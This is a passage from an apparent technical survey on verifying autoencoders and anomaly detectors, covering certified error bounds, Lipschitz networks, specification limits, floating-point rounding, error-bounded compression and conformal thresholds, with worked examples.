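The bound has two conditions:

- **The input:** It must lie beyond the intervals of all the boxes, by a fixed margin, in every active feature. A feature is active for a box if normal inputs have an average membership below 0.9 there. A value in a gap between two intervals does not count as outside.
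- **The decoder:** It must have a known Lipschitz bound. The certified version of DiffInt limits how much each layer can stretch its input, which keeps L close to 1.

On six datasets, Diop and Plantevit checked the inequality for the test inputs that lay outside every box and found no violations. The certified decoder reduced the mean AUC from 0.908 to 0.851. The drop was largest on the glass dataset, from 0.891 to 0.744. With the ordinary decoder, which has no certificate, DiffInt had the best average rank among 23 detectors on 48 datasets.

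The condition on the input excludes many real anomalies:

| Dataset | Mean number of active features per box | Test anomalies that meet the condition |
|---|---|---|
| glass | 2.5 | 100% |
| ionosphere | 17.1 | 10% |
| cardio | 17.7 | 0% |

An anomaly often has only a few abnormal features. Each abnormal feature cuts the weight of the boxes it violates to about an eighth or less, but if all the weights shrink equally, dividing by their total restores them. Diop and Plantevit therefore claim no lower bound on the error in this case. The inequality also held for such inputs in their tests, but the theorem does not explain why.

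A weaker bound covers every input. Two lists of non-negative numbers that each add up to 1 are at most √2 apart in L2, so the inequality always holds with κ = √2. For cardio, which has 21 features and L = 1.06, this subtracts about 0.33 from the average distance to g(f₀). The same limit may explain the loss of accuracy, because it keeps the certified decoder's outputs within 1.5 of each other in L2, while opposite corners of the scaled input space are 9.2 apart. The decoder can therefore reproduce only small differences between normal inputs.

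In either form, the bound proves detection only where it exceeds the threshold. It also applies to the input after DiffInt clips every feature to the range from −1 to 1. In the example with two sensors, clipping turns (100, 100) into (1, 1), which may be normal. Diop and Plantevit saw no anomaly hidden in this way, and on three datasets clipping changed the AUC by at most 0.012. A separate check that flags readings far outside the training range would remove this risk.

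### Learning the distance to normal data

*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) checks whether an input lies inside a large box and treats everything outside it as anomalous. Inside the box, a network scores each input by estimating its distance to the edge of the support, the set of possible normal inputs. The score is positive inside the support and negative outside.

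The network learns to separate normal data from artificial anomalies, which start at random points in the box and move towards the current boundary. If the artificial anomalies fill the rest of the box apart from a narrow gap, the ideal network provably gives the correct distance, up to a small constant. A real network only approximates this ideal, so the proof does not guarantee that it flags any particular anomaly.

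The design guarantees that the network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its score changes by at most 1 for each unit of L2 distance. A single run of the network can therefore verify a whole region without a solver. If an input scores −2, every input less than 2 away from it also has a negative score and is flagged. To prove that the network flags every input in a box where each of 35 measurements can vary by up to 0.25 in either direction, we only need a score below −1.48 at the centre. The lower an anomaly's score, the larger the changes under which it is guaranteed to stay flagged.

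But the guarantee requires an anomaly that the network already flags. A function that gives every input the same positive score is also 1-Lipschitz, yet it flags nothing. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) has a similar limitation. It proves a limit on how fast its score can change as the input changes, but it shows only that anomalies score higher on average, in an idealised model where normal data and anomalies come from separate Gaussian mixtures.

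Béthune and colleagues' results depend heavily on the data. With one MNIST digit as normal and the other nine as anomalies, the mean AUC was 0.955, compared with 0.948 for DeepSVDD. The AUC was provably at least 0.784 under any attack that changed each image by up to 0.14 in L2, and at least 0.575 for changes of up to 0.28. On CIFAR-10, the mean AUC without an attack was 0.574, below DeepSVDD's 0.648. When Béthune and colleagues trained on photographs of cats and used dogs as anomalies, the AUC barely exceeded 0.55. They point to a known weakness of L2 distance between pixels. A photograph of a dog can be closer to a photograph of a cat than two photographs of cats are to each other, so even an accurate distance would not separate cats from dogs.

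### Why nobody can list all anomalies

A solver needs a region to check, but we can't give it the set of all anomalies because nobody knows the distribution of future anomalies. Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* that the best possible detector would need this distribution, because it compares how likely an input is among normal data with how likely it is among anomalies. Unsupervised methods in effect assume that the distribution of anomalies is uniform, so they flag inputs that are rare among normal data.

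Training on only known anomalies can make a detector worse at catching new ones. In Lau and colleagues' example, a detector learns from healthy patients and from sick patients with high blood pressure, and is then given a patient with very low blood pressure. Suppose this reading has a density of 0.01 among healthy patients and 0.0001 among the known sick ones, on a scale where the uniform density is 1. The reading is 100 times as likely among the healthy, so the detector classifies it as normal. If half of the training anomalies are replaced with uniformly random readings, the density among anomalies rises to about 0.5. The ratio of healthy to anomalous density then falls from 100 to 0.02, and the detector flags the reading as an anomaly.

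A specification built from known anomalies also leaves out unknown ones. For example, a proof that the detector flags every case of high blood pressure does not show that it flags low blood pressure.

One could instead require a high reconstruction error wherever normal data are rare. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) states as an ideal that the error should be at or above one threshold wherever the density of the training data is at or below another. A verifier would need to know that density everywhere, but a finite training set gives only an estimate, which is least reliable where data are scarce.

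Some anomalies leave no trace in the input at all. *LLmFPCA-detect* (2025) considers records with measurements at irregular times, where an anomaly may change only values that nobody observed. If the anomaly affects an observed value with probability p, and the false-alarm rate is at most α even when it does not, then no detector can catch it with probability above

α + (1 − α)p.

With α = 0.05 and p = 0.6, the limit is 0.62. A larger network or a better proof method cannot raise it.

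### Claims that a verifier can still check

A specification can define anomalies by their distance from the training data instead of listing them. The claim would be that every input inside some large box but more than D from all training inputs has an error above τ. With L∞ distance, linear inequalities can express the distance condition, but each training signal of 35 measurements adds 70 inequalities, at least one of which must hold. Grouping the training data into a few boxes makes the formula much smaller.

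D cannot be too small, because the error changes continuously. If a training input has an error e below τ, and the network has Lipschitz constant L, the detector accepts every input within (τ − e)/(1 + L) of that training input, so the proof must fail in a band around the normal data. For the projection onto x₁ = x₂, the proof fails for every D if the large box includes enough of the line.

Named faults are often easier to specify. For example, a sensor stuck at one value produces a signal whose 35 measurements are all equal. These signals form a line segment, and a verifier can compute the smallest error along it. The exoskeleton results suggest that an autoencoder may well fail this test.

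Some designs guarantee detection of one kind of fault without a solver. In the version of DEAN without biases, outputs scale with the input, so if every submodel returns its target of 1 for a normal input, the same input multiplied by 100 scores 99. This scaling stops the detector from missing a reading that is 100 times too large, though it also made the detector sensitive to a slightly dimmed image.

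In the example with two sensors, suppose the true value t lies between −1 and 1 and the first sensor reads too high by an amount s between 1 and 2. The input is (t + s, t), and the projection's L∞ error is s/2, so a detector with any threshold below 0.5 provably catches every such fault. If both sensors read too high by the same amount, the input is (t + s, t + s) and the error is 0, so no threshold can catch the fault. A limit on the individual readings or a third, independent sensor could catch it.

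## What a proved bound allows one to conclude

A proved worst-case error applies only to one function on one region of inputs. Users want to draw wider conclusions from it, for example that the autoencoder never confuses two kinds of heartbeat, or that the program in a medical device will stay within the bound. Such conclusions need further premises, some of which do not hold.

### Keeping two clusters apart

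An autoencoder that compresses data for a later program should not give inputs from different clusters the same code. Böing and colleagues derive a guarantee of this kind from worst-case errors. Two inputs with the same code have the same output, so two regions with no outputs in common also have no codes in common.

If r is the margin and w the worst-case error, every output lies within r + w of the centre of its input's box. In the fourth window of the heartbeat data, the outputs for one class therefore lie within 0.25 + 1.078 = 1.328 of that class's average, and those for the other within 0.25 + 0.953 = 1.203. The two sets of outputs cannot overlap if the averages differ by more than 1.328 + 1.203 = 2.531 at some time step. The search was accurate only to 0.025, so each worst-case error could be up to 0.025 higher, and a strict proof requires a difference of more than 2.581.

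| Time window | Gap required between class averages | Separation proved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.312 | no |
| 2 | 2.282 | no |
| 3 | 2.094 | no |
| 4 | 2.531 | yes |

The proof succeeded only in the fourth window, although the second and third required smaller gaps between the class averages. The averages must be closer together in those two windows, so the result depends on the shape of the heartbeats as well as on the quality of the network.

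A failed proof does not show that the codes overlap, because the calculation allows the outputs to fill a whole box around each average, and the real outputs may occupy a small part of it. A solver can check the codes directly, using a formula that contains two copies of the encoder and requires an input from each region such that the two codes are equal. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the regions share no codes. Böing and colleagues write that they could not check the codes directly because they have no control over where the encoder places them, but this check does not require that control.

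In his dissertation, Böing suggests, as future work, a faster check that over-approximates the two sets of codes and tests whether the approximations overlap. This would be easy for the heartbeat network because its encoder has a single layer. Over a box with margin r, a neuron's weighted sum differs from its value at the centre by at most r times the sum of the absolute weights. If at least one neuron's output ranges for the two boxes do not overlap, the two sets of codes are disjoint.

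When the original proof succeeds, the two classes have disjoint codes, and their outputs lie on opposite sides of a threshold at one time step. In the heartbeat network, the decoder is a single affine layer, so the output at that time step is an affine function of the five code values. The threshold therefore gives a linear classifier on the codes that separates every input in one box from every input in the other, but this guarantee does not extend to heartbeats outside the boxes.

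### Facts about the network and facts about the data

Böing warns against confusing a description of an autoencoder with a description of the data. A proof that the detector flags every input in some box, for example, does not show that those inputs are anomalous, because the proof gives no reason to assume that the detector is right about them. If we retrain the network from different random weights, the flagged region will probably change even though the data have not.

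In the two-sensor example, a solver could prove that the detector accepts every reading on the line x₁ = x₂ near (100, 100). The proof would hold even if both sensors were broken, because it is only about the network.

We can use a random sample to estimate what fraction of future inputs will fall inside a region A. If at least 98% do, and the worst-case error over A is w, then at least 98% of future inputs have an error of at most w. However, we could use the same sample to estimate how often the error exceeds w, without any proof. The proof becomes useful if the mix of inputs inside A changes later, because the direct estimate would then be out of date but the bound would still hold for every input in A.

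### Measuring the error during use

A program can calculate an autoencoder's reconstruction error on each new input by running the network once and subtracting the output from the input. It can't do the same for a classifier, because nobody knows the right class of a new input in advance. A user who needs errors below 0.9 could discard every autoencoder output with an error of 0.9 or more. This check works for a network of any size and inputs from any region, which is a serious objection to spending an hour on a proof about five neurons.

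The objection is weaker when detecting a failure during use is too late to prevent harm. A monitor on an aircraft can detect that a reconstructed signal is unreliable, but the pilot still has to manage without the signal. A proof made before deployment can show that no input in the region will produce an unreliable reconstruction.

In some systems, neither the sender nor the receiver can measure the error, because the sender has only the original and the receiver has only the reconstruction. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) considers networks that compress a message, such as an image, and send the code over a noisy channel. A verifier can prove in advance that the quality of the reconstruction stays above some minimum for every disturbance of the code within a given range.

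Measurement also cannot replace a proof about false alarms. When the reconstruction error is the anomaly score, the detector raises an alarm because the measured error is high, so that measurement cannot also show whether the alarm is false. Similarly, a user of a denoiser cares about the distance between its output and the clean signal, which cannot be measured during use because the clean signal is unknown.

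Böing and colleagues also want guarantees that engineers can combine, as in the software method design by contract. Each component has a guarantee about its output that holds if its input meets some requirement. Suppose the component after the autoencoder f computes a function g with Lipschitz constant K. If the reconstruction error is at most w, then g(f(x)) differs from g(x) by at most Kw. With w = 0.3 and K = 2, the difference is at most 0.6. A monitor could also enforce this error limit, but the later component would then have to handle missing inputs.

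### Storing corrections

Scientists who compress the results of large simulations often need a guarantee that no value changes by more than some limit e. Error-bounded compression provides this guarantee. The compressor has the original data, so it can calculate the network's errors and store corrections for them.

*Exploring Autoencoder-based Error-bounded Compression for Scientific Data* (2021) presents AE-SZ, which divides the data into blocks and predicts each one with either an autoencoder or a simpler method. AE-SZ rounds the prediction errors in steps whose size depends on e and stores them with the compressed codes.

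For example, let e = 0.1, and suppose the autoencoder predicts 5.00 where the true value is 5.37. The compressor can divide the difference of 0.37 by 2e = 0.2 and store the nearest whole number, 2. The decompressor makes the same prediction, adds 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and returns 5.40, which is off by 0.03. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.2 never leaves an error above 0.1, however bad the prediction was. A poor autoencoder only makes the file larger, because larger and more varied corrections take up more space.

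Better networks have not removed the need for this step. *Neural Residual Modeling for Scientific Data Compression under Guaranteed Error Bounds* (2026) uses a second network to correct most of the first one's errors, but still adds a final stage to enforce the limit, because training reduces the total error without bounding the error of any single value. According to *Residual Modeling for High-Fidelity Learned Compression of Scientific Data* (2026), a learned compressor called CAESAR achieves up to ten times the compression ratio of the conventional compressor SZ3 at moderate limits, but corrections come to take up most of the storage as the limit tightens.

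Corrections also let a compressor get below the error floor set by the bottleneck. On the heartbeat boxes that floor is 0.25, but a compressor can still meet a limit of 0.01 because the corrections carry information that the code lacks. A proved worst-case error could help to plan storage. If that error is 1.45 and e = 0.1, the stored whole numbers run from −7 to 7, so four bits per value are always enough.

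This method is no use for an anomaly detector that relies on reconstruction error, because the corrections would repair anomalies as well as normal inputs.

### From real numbers to a running program

QUGA's proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, and the solver Z3 calculates with exact fractions. But computers usually run the network with floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits. In the common 32-bit format, rounding can change the result of each addition or multiplication by about six parts in 100 million.

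The order of operations then matters. In this format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 from the sum gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore produce different outputs from the same network, and both outputs may differ from that of the function in the proof.

A bound on the rounding error can close this gap. For a sum of n products wᵢxᵢ, the rounding error is at most about

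n · u · Σᵢ |wᵢxᵢ|, with u ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸.

Each ReLU neuron in the heartbeat network adds 35 products and a constant. If their absolute values add up to 100, the rounding error is at most about 36 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × 100, or 0.0002, much smaller than the search's accuracy of 0.025. One also has to calculate how much the later layers can amplify this error. If the total effect on the reconstruction error is at most η, the running program's worst-case error is at most w + η.

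Rounding can turn on a neuron that should be off, but the output does not jump, because the ReLU function is continuous. A detector's decision, however, changes abruptly when the score crosses the threshold. To rule out false alarms in the running program, a proof must therefore show that the largest anomaly score is below τ − η, where η now bounds the rounding error in the score.

Changing a network after verification can cause much larger differences. Developers often store the weights as 8-bit integers to run networks on small devices. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, the available values are about 0.008 apart, so a weight can change by up to 0.004. This is tens of thousands of times the rounding error of a 32-bit floating-point number. The converted network computes a different function, so it needs its own proof.

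The solver may also make rounding errors. Mixed-integer solvers usually work in floating point and may accept a value such as 0.00001 as zero. If b takes that value in the constraint w ≤ u·b, with a very loose limit of u = 10,000, a neuron that should be off could output 0.1. This error can only make the computed maximum too high, so the bound still holds. But rounding can also make a solver discard a branch that contains the true maximum. A verifier can have ordinary bugs as well, as Tobler and colleagues showed with their false certificates.

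### Checking predictions against known equations

So far the proofs have compared the network's output with its input. If we have an independent model of the world, we can try to prove that the output is correct.

Ledda, Deplano and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Autoencoder-based Models for Dynamical Systems*, study networks that predict the behaviour of a physical system. The encoder compresses the system's last 100 inputs and outputs, and the decoder predicts the next output. Ledda and colleagues combine the network with the system's equations, which determine the true next output, in a single mixed-integer program. They use it to search for the input sequence that leads to the worst prediction.

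The largest squared error was 56.40 for a linear system with three state variables and 58.98 for a vehicle that changes gear. The solver took less than a second for each, partly because the networks were small, with six neurons in each hidden layer. For a pair of connected water tanks, it found a squared error of 31.92 in about four seconds. The equations for the tanks contain square roots, and the solver could not guarantee that it had found the maximum, so 31.92 is only a lower bound on the largest squared error.

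These errors are large. For the vehicle, the square root of the squared error is about 7.7, while the tested speeds range from 0 to 10. If both figures use the same scale, the network's prediction can be off by about three-quarters of the range. This may be partly because the search for the vehicle allowed inputs of up to 4 in either direction, while the training inputs came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The proof covers only sequences that start with every state variable at zero.

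This method requires the system's equations, which could be used to make the predictions without the network. But Ledda and colleagues point out that control programs use such networks in place of the original model, so engineers need to know how much the two can differ.

### Working backwards from measurements

There is a stronger reason to use a network when we need to solve the known equations in reverse. If we know how much fuel is in an aircraft's tank and how far the aircraft is tilted, we can use physics to calculate what the pressure sensors should read. A fuel gauge has to estimate the amount of fuel from the readings. In *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks*, a statistical method for doing this took 26 seconds per estimate on average, while a neural network took about six millionths of a second and was more accurate.

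The network estimates the mass of fuel from nine pressure readings and three acceleration readings. The proof compares this estimate with the true mass for every fuel level, tilt and air pressure in the chosen ranges. Because the shape of the tank came from lookup tables, the proof required solving the problem separately in 7,488 cells, which took about an hour and a half on 148 processor cores.

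The largest error was about 15%, and in most cells the bound was between 5% and 10%. Random sampling found much smaller errors, even with 63,000 samples for each range of fuel mass. Running the solver's worst cases through the original physical model gave errors close to the proved bounds. The over-approximation therefore added little, and most of the difference between the sampled errors and the bounds arose because random sampling missed the worst cases.

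Sensor noise follows a normal distribution in this model, so it has no upper limit. The proof covers noise of up to three standard deviations in each of the 12 readings. A single reading stays within that limit with probability 99.73%, so all 12 stay within it with probability 0.9973¹², or 96.81%. The proof does not cover the other 3.19% of cases, and these percentages depend on the noise model being right.

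### Specifying the world and the sensor

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, had already proposed a general specification of this type. It consists of a state space, which contains all relevant states of the world, and an observation process, which determines the inputs each state can produce. The state also determines the correct answer.

In one example, a network estimates a camera's sideways position and viewing angle from a 32×32-pixel image of a road. An algorithm called Tiler divides the possible positions and angles into small tiles. For each tile, it calculates each pixel's possible range of brightness, then bounds the network's outputs over all images within those ranges. If the true position in a tile lies between 3.0 and 3.1, and the network's estimate lies between 2.8 and 3.3, the error is at most 0.3.

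Tiler proved that the error in position never exceeds 12.66 units, or 15.8% of the range, and that the error in angle never exceeds 7.13°, or 5.9%. Testing found errors of up to 9.12 units and 4.08°, so the bounds are at most 1.4 and 1.8 times the true maximum errors. The proved bound on the position error was below 2.65 units across 99% of the state space. The calculation used 960,000 tiles and took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

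This kind of specification gives the user a principled way to choose the region, since it covers the inputs that the world can produce. It would also suit an autoencoder that removes noise from sine waves. The state would be where in the cycle the recording starts, and the observation process would add a limited amount of noise. The correct output would be the clean wave, so a network that always returned the same wave would fail. If we divided the cycle into 629 tiles, each value of a clean wave with amplitude 1 would change by less than 0.01 within a tile, so each box would be barely wider than the noise.

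The specification can also reveal a limit of the sensor. If the camera produces the same image at positions 10 and 14, any network must have an error of 2 or more for at least one of them. A bottleneck also sets a minimum error, but here the camera loses the information before it reaches the network.

The number of tiles grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so Yang and Rinard expect the method to work well only when there are few variables. The modelled observation process must also match reality. Their model road has no shadows and their model camera never has a dirty lens, so the proof does not cover images affected by shadows or dirt on the lens. They know of no practical way to tell whether the model could produce a given image. They can only check whether the image lies in one of the boxes, which also contain images the model cannot produce.

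### Proving safety in the compressed space

Compression can help to prove that a whole system is safe. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) shows this for a robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The robot's state consists of its position and 24 distance readings, 26 numbers in all. Dividing each number into just ten intervals would give 10²⁶ cells. Reed and colleagues train an encoder that compresses the state to two numbers, then carry out the proof in two dimensions.

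Many states share a code and may behave differently, so Reed and colleagues consider all the states that share a code and track every code that any of them could reach next. The decoder helps to train the encoder but plays no part in the guarantee. One could instead try to bound the reconstruction error and treat each code as standing for every state within that bound of the decoded one.

One method divides the two-dimensional space of codes into cells. It learns the possible moves between cells from recorded examples of the system's behaviour, using a statistical model with a known error bound. A cell passes only if every possible path from it reaches the goal and avoids the obstacles. The result applies to every original state whose code lies in that cell.

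On average, 48.15% of the area of the code space passed, with a confidence of at least 99.99%. This is a share of the codes, which may differ from the share of situations the robot will meet. Near one obstacle, Reed and colleagues show a safe path and an unsafe path that start from the same cell. No sound method can approve that cell, because it contains states that need different answers.

The approach can still verify many more states than a direct proof. In an example with six state variables and an obstacle, almost half of the code space passed verification. A direct attempt in the original state space ran for 3,064 seconds and proved success only for states already at the goal. But the guarantee requires a restricted, convex encoder design, assumptions about how smoothly the system behaves, and enough data to learn an accurate model of the system.

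### Statistical guarantees

When nobody has an independent model, a random sample can still support guarantees about new data. Conformal prediction is a general method that can set an anomaly threshold with a known false-alarm rate. Take n normal inputs that played no part in training, calculate their anomaly scores and sort them. To limit the false-alarm rate to α, set τ to the score in position

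⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉,

counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 inputs and α = 1%, τ is the 990th score.

The guarantee holds because the score of a new normal input from the same source as the other 999 is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The score exceeds τ only if it is among the top ten, which has a probability of at most 1%. This argument applies to detectors of any size or design and requires no solver. A bank that checks 10,000 honest payments a day could expect about 100 false alarms, compared with about 2,000 under Böing's threshold.

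The 1% is an average over possible samples as well as new inputs. For a particular sample of 999, the true rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. The rate may be much higher for an unusual group of customers if it is low enough for the others. If customers' habits change, or if someone deliberately alters honest payments to trigger alarms, the new inputs no longer come from the same source as the sample and the guarantee no longer applies. A worst-case proof still holds in both cases for any input inside its region.

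For a bank, the total number of false alarms probably matters more than the worst possible payment, so the statistical guarantee is the better choice. It is less suitable when a single failure could be catastrophic. Conformal prediction needs about a billion normal inputs to guarantee a false-alarm rate of one in a billion. *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* describes the same problem in aviation, where showing a rate of one failure per billion hours would take at least a billion hours of testing, or more than 100,000 years. The paper adds that the guarantee no longer holds if the test inputs come from even a slightly wrong distribution.

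A sample can also bound the average error, and here a worst-case proof is useful. Suppose every reconstruction error lies between 0 and B. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average is at most

sample average + B · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

A proved worst-case error gives an upper limit B on the error for inputs in the region. Without such a limit, a few rare inputs with enormous errors could dominate the true average and never appear in the sample. With B = 1.5, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.018, so if the sample average is 0.2, the true average is at most 0.218, with 95% confidence.
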